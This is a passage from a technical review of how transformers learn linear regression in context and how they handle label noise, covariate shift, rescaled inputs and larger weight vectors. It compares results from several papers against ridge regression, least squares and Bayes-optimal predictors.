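In the reverse case, a model trained on noisy labels is given clean ones. These prompts are still within the support of the training distribution, so the Bayes predictor is still ridge regression with the training penalty. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran this test in 20 dimensions in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. On clean prompts, their transformer trained with noise performed much like ridge regression, and worse than both least squares and a transformer trained without noise.

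Hill and colleagues take this result as further evidence that the learned mechanism depends on the training distribution and that transformers do not simply learn least squares. The result supports that conclusion, but the Bayesian account also predicts it. Ridge regression is also a learning algorithm, and it is the right one under the noisy prior.

The unnecessary penalty adds less error as examples accumulate. With a penalty of 1 and clean labels, ridge regression has a normalised error of about 0.12 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. This may be why Cheng and colleagues found that training with noise did little harm. They trained models of three sizes at noise levels from 0 to 1 and tested each across the same range. On clean prompts, the two larger sizes did about as well with heavy training noise as without it, while the smallest did notably worse. Once the test noise exceeded about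 0.5, models trained with more noise were clearly better than those trained with little or none.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, tried to repair the mismatch without retraining. They studied a single simplified attention layer in 50 dimensions, with parameters set by a formula for training noise of 0.1. With as many examples as dimensions, the layer fell further behind the Bayes predictor as the test noise grew. They then adjusted the attention temperature, a number that divides the attention scores. In this layer, a higher temperature shrinks every prediction by the same factor. For a test prompt in which only the noise differs from training, the best temperature is approximately

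τ = 1 + (d + σ²)/k

They report that this adjustment closes the gap. But the formula gives a temperature of about 2 at k = d even when the noise matches training, so much of the improvement comes from correcting the initial parameters. Demir and Doğan's error formula also implies that the gap closes only under heavy noise, because a single shrinkage factor cannot replace inverting XᵀX when the noise is mild. At a noise variance of 1, the best temperature leaves a normalised error of about 0.51, compared with 0.14 for ridge regression. At a variance of 100, twice that of the signal, the two errors are 0.75 and 0.73.

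### Training on several noise levels

If the noise level varies between training prompts, the Bayes predictor must infer it from each prompt. It averages the ridge predictions for the possible noise levels, weighted by how well each level explains the labels, so noisier prompts get a larger penalty. When a prompt has more examples than dimensions, the residuals of the linear fit provide much of the information about its noise level. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs a transformer that adapts the penalty to each prompt through validation within the prompt, and proves a guarantee for pretraining on mixed noise levels.

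In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) showed that training can also produce adaptive shrinkage. Their networks use linear attention, which omits the softmax step. Each prompt had 20 examples in 10 dimensions and its own noise standard deviation. In one set of experiments, they drew this standard deviation uniformly between zero and a maximum of up to 7.

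Their analysis identifies two mechanisms. One rescales the labels by a factor that falls as the sum of their squares rises. This approximates ridge regression because, when XᵀX is close to kI, the ridge estimate is about k/(k + σ²) times the least-squares estimate. With 20 examples (k = 20), that ratio is 0.95 for σ = 1 but 0.44 for σ = 5. The other mechanism takes smaller gradient steps when the residuals are large. Large weights also produce large labels, so rescaling alone could shrink the estimate too much even when noise is low. Residuals distinguish noise from large weights better than label size does.

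Networks with five or more layers matched or beat a ridge regression that estimated the noise from the residuals and had two other parameters tuned for each problem. That noise estimate is imprecise, because 20 examples in 10 dimensions leave only ten degrees of freedom, which gives the variance a relative error of about 45%. A more restricted network, without the terms that respond to the size of the labels, behaved like ridge regression with one constant penalty, so mixed training produces adaptive shrinkage only if the architecture can express it.

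How these models behave at noise levels outside the training mixture is less clear. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer trained on tasks of mixed difficulty can adapt optimally to each, and that this guarantee holds under certain distribution shifts. However, its experiments vary the smoothness of the function, not the label noise. Vladymyrov and colleagues tested unseen noise levels on networks trained only with noise standard deviations of 1 and 3. The network with unrestricted weight matrices had lower error than the one with diagonal matrices on the training mixture, but higher error on unseen levels.

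## Linear attention: an exact formula for the effect of covariate shift

The errors on rescaled inputs suggest that a trained network stores the usual size of its inputs in its parameters instead of estimating it from each prompt. This is hard to establish for a 12-layer network, but it can be proved for a much simpler one. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, derives an exact formula for the prediction of a single trained layer of linear attention on any prompt, including prompts unlike the training data.

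### The trained layer

An attention layer scores each example against the query and outputs a weighted sum of the examples. Softmax attention exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights. In this model, each example is a column containing xᵢ and yᵢ, and the query is a column containing x_q and a zero. The prediction is the layer's output in place of the zero.

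The training prompts contain N noiseless examples, with weights from N(0, I) and inputs from N(0, Λ), where the covariance matrix Λ is the same for every prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. The loss is not convex in the layer's parameters, but they prove that training from a suitable small initialisation still reaches a global minimum. On a test prompt with M examples, the trained layer then predicts

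ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

The layer computes the average (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ from the prompt. For noiseless labels this average equals Sw, where S = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. Least squares recovers w by multiplying the average by S⁻¹, which it computes from the same prompt. The layer instead multiplies by Γ⁻¹, which is learned in training and is the same for every prompt. This gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent from zero with Γ⁻¹ in place of the step size.

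To derive Γ, suppose the layer can apply only one fixed matrix B to Sw. The average squared error is smallest when B E[S²] = Λ. For N Gaussian inputs, E[S²] = (1 + 1/N) Λ² + (tr(Λ)/N) Λ = ΓΛ, so the best B is Γ⁻¹. If S always equalled Λ, the best B would be Λ⁻¹. The extra terms in Γ account for the random variation of S from prompt to prompt. They shrink the prediction and vanish as the training prompts get longer.

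With Λ = I, 20 dimensions and N = 40, Γ is (1 + 1/40 + 20/40) I, or 1.525 I. On ordinary prompts of 40 examples the layer has a normalised error of 0.34, so it is a poor regressor even without any shift. Longer test prompts reduce the error only to 0.12, because the layer still divides by 1.525 as S approaches the identity, and so returns 0.66 of the true output. For Λ = I this remaining error is ((d + 1)/(N + d + 1))², which depends on the length of the training prompts but not on the test prompt. The general error bound likewise has one term of order 1/M and another of order 1/N².

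### Changes to the labels, the query and the inputs

The prediction is linear in the labels, so tripling the weight vector triples the prediction and leaves the normalised error unchanged. Label noise adds the term x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ εᵢxᵢ to the prediction, which has mean zero and variance proportional to 1/M. In the 20-dimensional example, unit noise raises the normalised error by 0.43/M, or about 0.01 with 40 examples. Even if the labels come from a nonlinear function, the layer's error is close to that of the best linear predictor for the data when both training and test prompts are long.

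Changing only the query also does little harm. If the examples still come from N(0, Λ) and the prompt is long, Γ⁻¹S is close to the identity and the prediction is close to w·x_q for any query. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett add that the prediction is zero when the query is orthogonal to all the examples, as Garg and colleagues observed in their network. In the formula this holds for Λ = I, but for other covariances, multiplying by Γ⁻¹ can move Sw out of the span of the examples, so the prediction need not be zero.

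If every input, including the query, is multiplied by c and the weights stay the same, the labels also grow by a factor of c. Each term in the prediction multiplies together the query, an example input and a label, so the prediction grows by a factor of c³. The correct answer grows only by c, so the ratio of the prediction to the correct answer is multiplied by c². On long prompts in the 20-dimensional example, this ratio is c²/1.525.

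| Factor c on the inputs | Predicted ÷ true output, long prompts | Normalised error, long prompts | Normalised error, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.90 | 24 | 42 |

Least squares has a ratio of 1 and an error of zero in every row. Doubling the inputs is enough to make the layer do worse than always predicting zero. A smaller increase can improve its predictions. If the inputs are 23% larger than in training, c² is about 1.525 and the ratio on long prompts is 1, because the shift happens to cancel the shrinkage.

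A shift in the input mean has a similar effect. If the mean moves from zero to m, S approaches Λ + mmᵀ, and the layer overestimates the contribution of the direction of m. This result depends on the model. Demir and Doğan find that their simplified attention layer tolerates a change in the input mean but not a change in the covariance, because one of its weight matrices fits the training covariance.

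### When more data removes the error

*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to vector labels. Each task is an invertible matrix A, and the label of an input x is A⁻¹x. The paper bounds the error of a single linear-attention layer under both kinds of shift. When the test inputs have covariance Σ′ instead of the training covariance Σ, the bound includes a term proportional to the size of Σ − Σ′ that does not shrink with more training tasks or longer prompts. An upper bound does not prove that the error persists, but the factor of c² above shows that it does for rescaled inputs.

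Cole and colleagues' bound for task shift includes the distance between the training and test tasks divided by the length of the test prompt, so this term approaches zero as the prompt gets longer. The result requires diverse training tasks, meaning that any parameters that are optimal for them on long prompts are also optimal for the test tasks.

A simple case shows why vector labels need this condition. On long prompts the layer predicts PA⁻¹ΣQx_q, where P and Q are matrices fixed by training. Setting P = I and Q = Σ⁻¹ gives the right answer, A⁻¹x_q, for every task matrix A. But if all the training tasks are diagonal matrices, any invertible diagonal P works equally well if Q = Σ⁻¹P⁻¹. Training can therefore reach zero error with a solution that fails on non-diagonal test matrices, as most of these do. When the label is a single number, P is also a single number and the ambiguity disappears,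 so the layer of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett handles any weight vector.

### Training on varied covariances

The layer stores Λ⁻¹ because every training prompt has the same Λ. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also analyse training in which Λ varies between prompts, so that no single stored matrix suits them all. For each prompt they draw a new diagonal Λ with independent random entries. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the layer still stores only one number for each direction. On long prompts that number is E[λ²]/E[λ³], where λ is the random variance of the inputs in that direction.

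In the paper's example, the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so E[λ²] = 2 and E[λ³] = 6. The stored number is then 1/3, and the layer's prediction in a direction with variance λ is λ/3 times the true contribution. Since λ averages 1, the expected prediction for a fixed query is one third of the true value.

This average somewhat understates the layer's accuracy. A real query comes from the same distribution as the examples, so the directions with large variances, where λ/3 is higher, contribute more to the output. Weighted by their contribution, the ratios average 2/3, and the normalised error is 1/3. A layer trained on long prompts with Λ = I would have an error of 3 on the same test prompts. Varied training cuts the error to a ninth, but the error is still large for a problem that least squares solves exactly. Larger inputs also still increase the error, which for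 the layer with varied training rises to 6.3 if the inputs double and to 43 if they triple.

More layers could in principle do better, because repeated gradient steps can approximate S⁻¹. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies linear attention with L layers, each of which takes one gradient step. If all training prompts have the same covariance Σ and the prompts are long, extra layers don't help, because one step with Σ⁻¹ already gives zero error. On test prompts with covariance Σ′, the unlearned part of the weight vector w is (I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)ᴸw.

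For inputs rescaled by c, this gives a normalised error of (1 − c²)²ᴸ. At half the usual scale, the error falls from 0.56 with one layer to 0.10 with four. At twice the usual scale, it rises from 9 to 6,561. Extra layers help with small inputs because each step removes part of the remaining error. Once c exceeds √2, each step overshoots by more than the error it started with, so adding layers makes the prediction worse.

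Bordelon and colleagues also train on covariances that they rotate at random for each prompt, which changes the directions but keeps the variances the same. The model can no longer store an inverse covariance, so it learns gradient descent with the same step size in all directions. Depth now reduces the error even when the number of examples is unlimited. They call the result a general-purpose algorithm, but it is general only over the directions of the inputs, not their scale. After L layers, the remaining error in a direction with variance v is proportional to (1 − γv/L)ᴸ, where γ is a constant fixed by training. Because every training prompt has the same set of variances, training fits γ to that set, and the iteration diverges on inputs for which γv/L exceeds 2.

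Deep softmax networks benefit more from varied training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett followed the procedure of Garg and colleagues to train networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional problems, with up to 40, 70 or 100 examples per training prompt. Some networks saw only the identity covariance during training, while others saw a new diagonal covariance with exponentially distributed variances in each prompt. The test prompts used random covariances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, equivalent to multiplying the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

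The networks trained on the identity covariance handled random covariances at the original scale, which the single-layer theory would not suggest, but failed at variance scales 4 and 9. Training on random covariances improved results at these larger scales, though networks trained this way still did not match least squares at scale 9.

The training distribution may explain part of the remaining failure. The expected squared length of a prompt's inputs is the sum of 20 independent exponential variances, which has mean 20 and standard deviation 4.5. The training prompts therefore differ widely in which directions vary most, but little in the overall size of their inputs. Almost none have an expected squared length of 180, as at scale 9. A network trained on such data can learn to handle different shapes of input distribution and still rely on a nearly constant overall scale.

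*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result in eight dimensions. Their transformer predicts both the output and its own uncertainty. For each training prompt, they draw the eight input variances uniformly between 0 and 2. They test on four other input distributions. One has variance 4 in every direction, two have variance 8/i or 8/i² in the i-th direction, and the last randomly rotates the 8/i distribution.

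Liu and colleagues conclude that the varied training makes the network robust to these shifts. Their tests do go beyond the training data, in which variances never exceed 2 and covariances are always diagonal. But the only test that enlarges inputs equally in all directions makes them twice as large as in the average training prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's networks failed most clearly when inputs were tripled, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

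### Prompts longer than those in training

In their experiments, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also found, unexpectedly, that the error spiked when a test prompt had more examples than any training prompt. This happened with both kinds of training and on both fixed and random test covariances. They could not explain why the spike was smaller on test prompts with larger variances.

The regression problem doesn't explain the spike, because noiseless examples beyond the twentieth are redundant. In the formula for the single layer, error on ordinary prompts falls steadily as M grows, with no spike.

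Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conjecture that the cause lies in GPT-2's positional encodings, which are learned vectors that mark each token's position in the sequence. The vectors start at random values, and training updates the vector for a position only if some training prompt reaches that position. In a test prompt longer than those, the network adds untrained random vectors to the extra examples. Zhang and colleagues cite as support a finding by Panwar and colleagues that removing the encodings improved predictions on longer prompts.

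Liu and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They point out that the GPT-2 module in a widely used software library adds positional encodings automatically, so researchers can include them unintentionally. They trained networks on prompts of up to 44 examples and tested them on up to 100, measuring how far the predicted uncertainty was from Bayes-optimal. Performance dropped sharply beyond 44 examples with the built-in encodings, but the predictions stayed close to optimal when the encodings were removed.

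They also trained networks with position numbers that started from a random offset, while keeping the prompts as short as before. Training therefore included high position numbers but no long prompts. These networks did much better at the positions the offsets had covered, so most of the failure comes from unfamiliar position encodings rather than from the number of examples.

Even without the encodings, networks trained only on prompts of 45 to 100 examples did worse on prompts with fewer than 20. Transferring from long prompts to short ones is harder than the reverse because the best prediction depends heavily on the prior when there are few examples and hardly at all when there are many.

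### From one linear layer to deep softmax networks

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett note that their layer and the network of Garg and colleagues are robust to the same changes and that both do poorly on rescaled inputs. They take this weakness as evidence that the network does not implement least squares. But the network behaves differently from the layer in other respects.

The most obvious difference is the size of the errors. With 40 examples and tripled inputs, the layer's normalised error is 42, while the 12-layer network's reported error is 0.58. The layer also cannot produce the network's error peak on noisy labels, because it never inverts S.

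The two differ even more clearly on skewed inputs. In the test by Garg and colleagues, where the strongest direction has a variance of 12.5, the layer with Γ = 1.525 I would overestimate that direction's contribution by a factor of 8.2, and its normalised error on long prompts would be about 33. The network does not show this overestimation in strong directions, so a stored inverse covariance cannot be its whole mechanism. An approximate solver tuned to the usual scale still fits its behaviour better.

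Softmax is one difference between the two models, but a single softmax layer can behave almost linearly. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses a property of Gaussian distributions. Softmax attention gives a token z a weight proportional to exp(u·z), where the vector u depends on the query. If the tokens come from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C, this weighting produces another Gaussian with mean m + Cu and the same covariance. In the limit of an infinitely long prompt, the layer's output is a fixed matrix times this new mean, so it is linear in u.

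Boursier and Boyer prove that a softmax layer approaches this limit as the prompt grows, and that the approximation holds throughout training. The results of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett therefore apply to one softmax layer with long Gaussian prompts. The problem with rescaled inputs also carries over, since multiplying the inputs by c multiplies C by c² while the stored parameters stay the same. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) makes a similar prediction for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian, and tests it on an attention layer with random weights. In that case the output matches the linear formula only up to a positive factor.

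On prompts of realistic length, softmax attention limits the error from covariate shift because its weights add up to one, so the prediction cannot exceed a fixed constant times the largest label in the prompt. When the inputs are scaled by c, the labels and true outputs also scale by c, and the ratio of prediction to truth stays bounded. In linear attention, that ratio grows as c². Boursier and Boyer's bound on how fast softmax attention converges to its linear limit also weakens for larger inputs. It guarantees that the squared difference between the two falls roughly as a power of the prompt length, with an exponent inversely proportional to the squared scale of the inputs. Tripling the inputs divides the exponent by nine, so the linear formula may need extremely long prompts to become accurate.

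Training can also move a softmax layer out of the linear regime. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare linear and softmax attention in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, using problems where the input variances follow different power laws. In their easier task, the query exactly matches one of the examples. During training, the softmax model's attention scores become so large that nearly all the weight goes to the matching example, and one layer solves the task by copying that example's label. This works for every set of variances they tried. The linear model cannot single out an example. Its output is a polynomial in the covariance, and it needs many more layers to learn the low-variance directions than the high-variance ones.

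In a harder task, the target is the average label of the two examples most similar to the query. The linear model stops improving after one or two layers, while the softmax model's error keeps falling towards a floor, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers.

These results show that a softmax model need not depend on the covariance of its inputs, but they do not show that it is robust to covariate shift, because Peng and colleagues trained and tested on the same variances. Copying also helps little in the standard setup, because none of the 40 random examples in 20 dimensions is likely to be close to the query, so a deep network has to combine many of them.

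Softmax attention can implement learning algorithms that linear attention cannot. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) studies classification, where the label is the sign of w·x. Let zᵢ be the input xᵢ multiplied by its label, and let the loss be the average of exp(−zᵢ·θ) for an estimate θ. The gradient of this loss is minus the average of zᵢ exp(−zᵢ·θ). A softmax layer that weights each zᵢ by exp(−zᵢ·θ) divides by the total of those weights, so its output is the negative gradient divided by the loss. Each layer therefore performs one step of normalised gradient descent, in which the steps do not shrink as the loss falls.

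Zhang and Cao train one such layer, apply it repeatedly and prove an error bound for data outside the training distribution. With n examples in d dimensions, the bound is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee does not carry over to regression, because in classification the predicted class depends only on the direction of w. An estimate that is nine times too long still gives the correct class, but it makes a regression prediction nine times too large.

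Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, give a guarantee for models that vary their response with the input distribution. Their transformers have no softmax, but they apply nonlinear functions to the tokens before combining them and another to the result. This lets the output depend on the token distribution more flexibly than a single stored matrix allows. Liu and Zhou draw many token distributions from a common source, train on samples from each, and prove that the average error on new distributions from that source tends to zero as the number of training distributions grows.

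The theorem requires the distributions to be not too different, on average, from a Gaussian reference, and a looser version of this condition gives a slower rate. It also requires very long prompts, with N³ tokens for N training distributions. Prompts in the framework contain inputs without labels, so the result does not directly cover regression from example pairs. The new distributions come from the same source as the training ones, so the theorem supports training on varied scales but does not cover a scale that the source never produces.

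## Weight vectors larger than those seen in training

Larger weight vectors do not harm least squares, because tripling the labels triples its predictions. Single-layer linear attention has the same property. Deep softmax networks are not guaranteed to have it, and researchers who tested them on larger weight vectors reached conclusions ranging from "relatively robust" to unable to extrapolate. These researchers trained on different priors and tested at different distances beyond them, and much of their disagreement disappears when the errors are put on a common scale.

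### Gaussian weights in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues multiplied the weight vectors in their test prompts by 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3. With 40 examples, the reported errors are 0.0012 at 1/3, 0.0008 at 1/2, 0.0016 at 2 and 0.0278 at 3, compared with 0.0006 for unscaled weights. The Bayes predictor is still least squares, which has zero error at every scale.

A weight vector from N(0, I) in 20 dimensions has an average length of 4.42, with a standard deviation of 0.70. Tripling the average length gives 13.2, which is 12.6 standard deviations above the average. Twice the average length is 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and the 32 million weight vectors in training probably included none that long.

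The network receives the labels but never the weights, and the labels are much closer to those seen in training than the weights are. Tripled weights give labels with a standard deviation of 13.4, and about one training label in 200 was at least that large. However, a prompt in which most of the labels are large is new to the network.

If the reported errors are divided by the rescaled variance, as seems likely, the network still explains 97% of the variance at a factor of 3, so "relatively robust" is a fair description up to that point. But the error grows 17-fold between factors of 2 and 3. The tests stop at 3, so they do not show how far the robustness extends.

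### A prior with only a few weight vectors

In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) used a network of the same size and the same Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, but a different prior. They fixed a list of m weight vectors, each of length √20 (about 4.47), with m equal to 5 or 20 in their main experiments. Each prompt used one vector from the list, chosen with equal probability. Some experiments added label noise of variance 1.

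When the labels are noisy, the posterior mean exists for every prompt. It is the same exponentially weighted average that Raventós and colleagues used for their finite pools. Pathak and colleagues measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of several reference methods. On ordinary prompts, the posterior mean's predictions were closest to the transformer's in every setting they tried.

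They then changed the test prompts by multiplying the weight vectors by 0.33, 0.5, 2 or 3, adding a fixed vector of length 0.25 to 1 to every weight vector, or multiplying the inputs by the same four factors. The transformer was fairly sensitive to scaled weights and tolerated small additive shifts. The posterior mean behaved similarly in both tests.

Bayes' rule gives zero probability to vectors outside the list, whatever the examples, so the posterior mean is always a weighted average of the m vectors. An average of vectors of length 4.47 has length at most 4.47, so the posterior mean cannot equal a tripled vector of length 13.4.

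Suppose the true weights are αw, where w is on the list and α is positive. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared residual of a listed vector v is ‖αw − v‖² plus the noise variance. This is smallest when v = w, because all the listed vectors have the same length. With enough examples, the posterior therefore concentrates on w, which has the right direction but not the right length unless α = 1, and the squared error is ‖αw − w‖² = 20(α − 1)².

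| Factor α on the weights | Error of the posterior mean ÷ 20 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.44 |

Pathak and colleagues divide squared errors by 20, as in the middle column, which makes enlarged weights look worse than shrunken ones. Relative to the size of the signal, however, the errors are larger for shrunken weights. At a factor of 0.33, the posterior mean has four times the squared error of always predicting zero, because every vector on its list is three times too long. A normalised error above 1 is therefore not always a sign of erratic failure, since following Bayes' rule under this prior can produce it.

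More examples make the posterior more confident but not more accurate. With noise of variance 1, the log odds between the chosen vector and one orthogonal to it grow by about 20α per example, so tripling the weights makes the posterior concentrate on the wrong vector three times as fast.

The additive shifts look harmless mainly because they are small. Adding a vector of length 1 gives a squared error of 1, or 0.05 after division by 20, which is no larger than the contribution of unit label noise. Doubling the weights moves them a distance of 4.47. In both cases, the error is the squared distance from the true weights to the nearest vector on the list.

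The transformer and the posterior mean behave differently when the inputs are rescaled. The true weights are still on the list of training weight vectors, so the posterior mean is accurate once there are enough examples to identify them. When the inputs are multiplied by κ, the log odds of the true vector over an orthogonal one grow by about 20κ² per example, which is still 2.2 at κ = 0.33. The transformer worked to some extent at factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2 but not at 3, where the posterior mean works well.

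Pathak and colleagues also prove that a transformer can compute the posterior mean exactly by storing the m vectors in its parameters and comparing their residuals. A network built that way would not fail on tripled inputs, so training must have produced a different computation that gives matching results on ordinary prompts. The sensitivity to large inputs is therefore an approximation error, unlike the sensitivity to scaled weights, which comes from the prior.

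### Straight lines with coefficients up to ten times larger

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) reached the most negative conclusion, working on a simpler problem. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, they trained networks of 1 to 18 layers on functions f(x) = ax + b of a single variable, drawing a, b and x from N(0, 1) in the main experiments. At test time they kept the distribution of x the same and drew a and b from Gaussians with standard deviations σ of up to 10.

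The 12-layer network's average squared error was 0.3 at σ = 3, 2.9 at σ = 5 and 73.5 at σ = 10. Two noiseless examples with different inputs determine the line, so least squares made no error on any of these tests. Adding layers reduced the transformer's error but did not eliminate it. At σ = 10, the error was 153 for a network with one layer and one attention head and 65 for a network with 18 layers. Always predicting zero gave an error of 199.

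Naim, Fouilhé and Asher found that the predictions have limits, which they call boundary values. When networks are trained on f(x) = ax + b with a, b and x uniform between −5 and 5, the labels can range from −30 to 30. For f(x) = 9x, the predictions of such a network follow the line until they reach about 30, then stay flat. Much further out, they become erratic. The researchers conclude that the networks memorise the smallest and largest labels seen in training and use them as limits.

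The limits of the networks trained on Gaussians do not quite fit that explanation. The 12-layer network's predictions stop at about ±13.7 when the target is f(x) = 10x, though roughly 500 of the 1.3 billion training labels are larger than that. A six-layer network trained on the same distribution stops at about ±12. A better description is that predictions flatten where training labels become rare, at a point that also depends on the network.

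In the 2025 paper that also tested wider input ranges, Naim and colleagues repeated the weight experiment with polynomials of degree one to six. They drew training inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and widened only the coefficient range at test time. For straight lines, the normalised error rises from 0.00002 to 0.02 when the range doubles, to 0.15 when it triples and to 0.65 when it is ten times as wide. For the other degrees, the error rises similarly and ends between 0.53 and 0.68.

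Most of the lines in the wider tests are outside the support of these networks' prior, which gives zero density to any line with a coefficient above 1 or below −1. Such lines make up 75% of the test when the range doubles and 99% when it is ten times as wide. Without noise, two examples determine the line, so the Bayes predictor is undefined on those prompts and the failure cannot count as a departure from it. The Gaussian networks' failure does count as one, because their prior covers every line and least squares is the correct answer.

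### Where the predictions level off

Comparing the uniform-trained network with two simple rules gives a better idea of what it does. The first rule computes the right answer and clips it at ±2, the largest possible training label. The second uses the training function closest to the true one, as a posterior that assumes a little label noise would after many examples. For straight lines, this means clipping each coefficient at ±1. The normalised errors of both rules can be calculated exactly.

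| Coefficient range at test | Transformer | Right answer, cut off at ±2 | Closest training function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| ±3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ±5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| ±10 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The transformer does better than the closest training function at every range and slightly worse than the cut-off rule at most ranges. It therefore extrapolates beyond the functions in its prior, as long as the outputs stay near the range of the training labels. A direct test also suggests that it works like the cut-off rule, which similar average errors alone do not prove. When Naim and colleagues multiplied every label in ordinary prompts by a constant, the transformer's predictions grew more slowly than the labels, whereas least-squares predictions grew in proportion.

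Removing the final normalisation layer did not reduce the error on larger weight vectors, although the layer is an obvious possible cause because it puts an upper bound on every prediction. Naim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical network without it. That network's squared error was 0.63 with the range tripled and 36 with the range ten times as wide, compared with 0.62 and 27 for the standard network.

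Even without the final normalisation layer, the prediction for a fixed query has a limit that no set of labels can exceed, because the remaining normalisation layers limit the labels' effect. Each position in the prompt has its own vector, and every layer of the network adds an update to it. The layer computes that update from normalised copies of the vectors, which have a maximum length, so the update also has a maximum size, however large the labels are. The position that produces the prediction starts from the query input alone, so the labels can affect it only through these updates.

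This follows from the update equations that Naim and colleagues give. They stress that the internal normalisation does not bound the network's vectors. However, the vectors are unbounded only because the starting vectors are, and the starting vector at the query position does not depend on the labels. The argument shows that predictions must eventually level off, but it does not show where. It also applies when linear attention replaces softmax in an otherwise standard network, which explains why that change helped so little. That network had a squared error of 30 at the widest range, although a single layer of linear attention without normalisation handles any scale of weights.

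Naim and colleagues also built a hybrid in which the transformer converts the inputs into 16 features and a ridge regression predicts the labels from those features. The labels bypass the transformer, so scaling them scales the predictions by the same factor. At the widest range, the squared error is 0.08, about the same fraction of the output variance as on ordinary prompts. However, the designer supplied the learning algorithm, so the result shows only that the transformer can provide suitable features for it.

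A less drastic fix was to divide each prompt's labels by their own scale and multiply the prediction by that same scale. This reduced the error far outside the training range but raised the squared error on ordinary prompts from 0.000009 to 0.10, more than a fifth of the output variance. Label size is therefore part of the problem, but this form of rescaling is too crude to solve it.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher propose a different mechanism, in which the network stores many input–output relationships from training and interpolates between those that best match the prompt. They present this as a hypothesis and have not located the mechanism inside a network. It is feasible for straight lines, which have only two coefficients. Near the centre of the prior, the closest of 32 million training lines is only about 0.0002 from a new line in coefficient space. But in 20 dimensions, the training weight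 vectors are too far apart for interpolation between them to explain the accuracy of Garg and colleagues' network.

The boundary values rule out exact least squares as the network's method. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher argue more broadly that these values rule out linear regression, but an approximate solver that works only for a limited range of label sizes would also produce them. Such a solver would fit the results in 20 dimensions better than stored relationships do.

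### Why the verdicts differ

Dividing each squared error by the variance of the true outputs puts the experiments on a common scale. The values for Garg and colleagues are on this scale only if their published errors already include this division.

| Model and prior | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 20 Gaussian weights | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.028 | not tested |
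| Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, two Gaussian coefficients, 12 layers | below 0.03 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Naim and colleagues, two uniform coefficients | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Posterior mean for the mixture of Pathak and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

At a factor of 3, the two networks trained on Gaussian weights have almost the same error, although one paper calls its network robust and the other says that its networks fail to learn linear functions. The conclusions differ partly because only Naim, Fouilhé and Asher test factors above 3, and partly because of how error is measured. At the scale where the raw squared error is 73.5, the network still explains 63% of the variance, so the raw error alone can make the failure look more complete than it is.

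The two papers also define success differently. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher say a network has learned linear functions only if it recovers a and b from the prompt, as linear regression does. Garg and colleagues ask whether the error stays low on a new prompt distribution. A network with a normalised error of 0.02 can fail the first, stricter test and still be useful.

The shape of the prior matters more than its dimension. A uniform prior is bounded, so when the coefficient range triples, 36% of the test labels are larger than any training label. A Gaussian prior occasionally produces labels of that relative size during training, and a model trained on it has about a tenth of the error at a factor of 3. The mixture is a more extreme case, because the weight vectors in its prior all have the same length. Pathak and colleagues used the same dimension and network size as Garg and colleagues, so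 neither can explain the difference between their results.

Enlarging a weight vector by a given factor makes it more improbable in higher dimensions. Tripling a vector of average length moves it 12.6 standard deviations from the average in 20 dimensions, but only 3.8 for a pair of Gaussian coefficients. About one pair in 1,200 is at least three times the average length, so training on straight lines included about 27,000 such pairs. A pair would have to be about nine times the average length to be as improbable as a tripled vector in 20 dimensions.

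When the weights are scaled up by a factor of 9, the 12-layer network for straight lines has a normalised error of 0.28, ten times that of Garg and colleagues' network at a factor of 3. The two networks' errors are closer when their weights are scaled by the same factor than when their weights are equally improbable under the training distribution. The size of the labels relative to training therefore seems to predict failure better than the improbability of the weights does, which would make sense if the normalisation layers limit the predictions.

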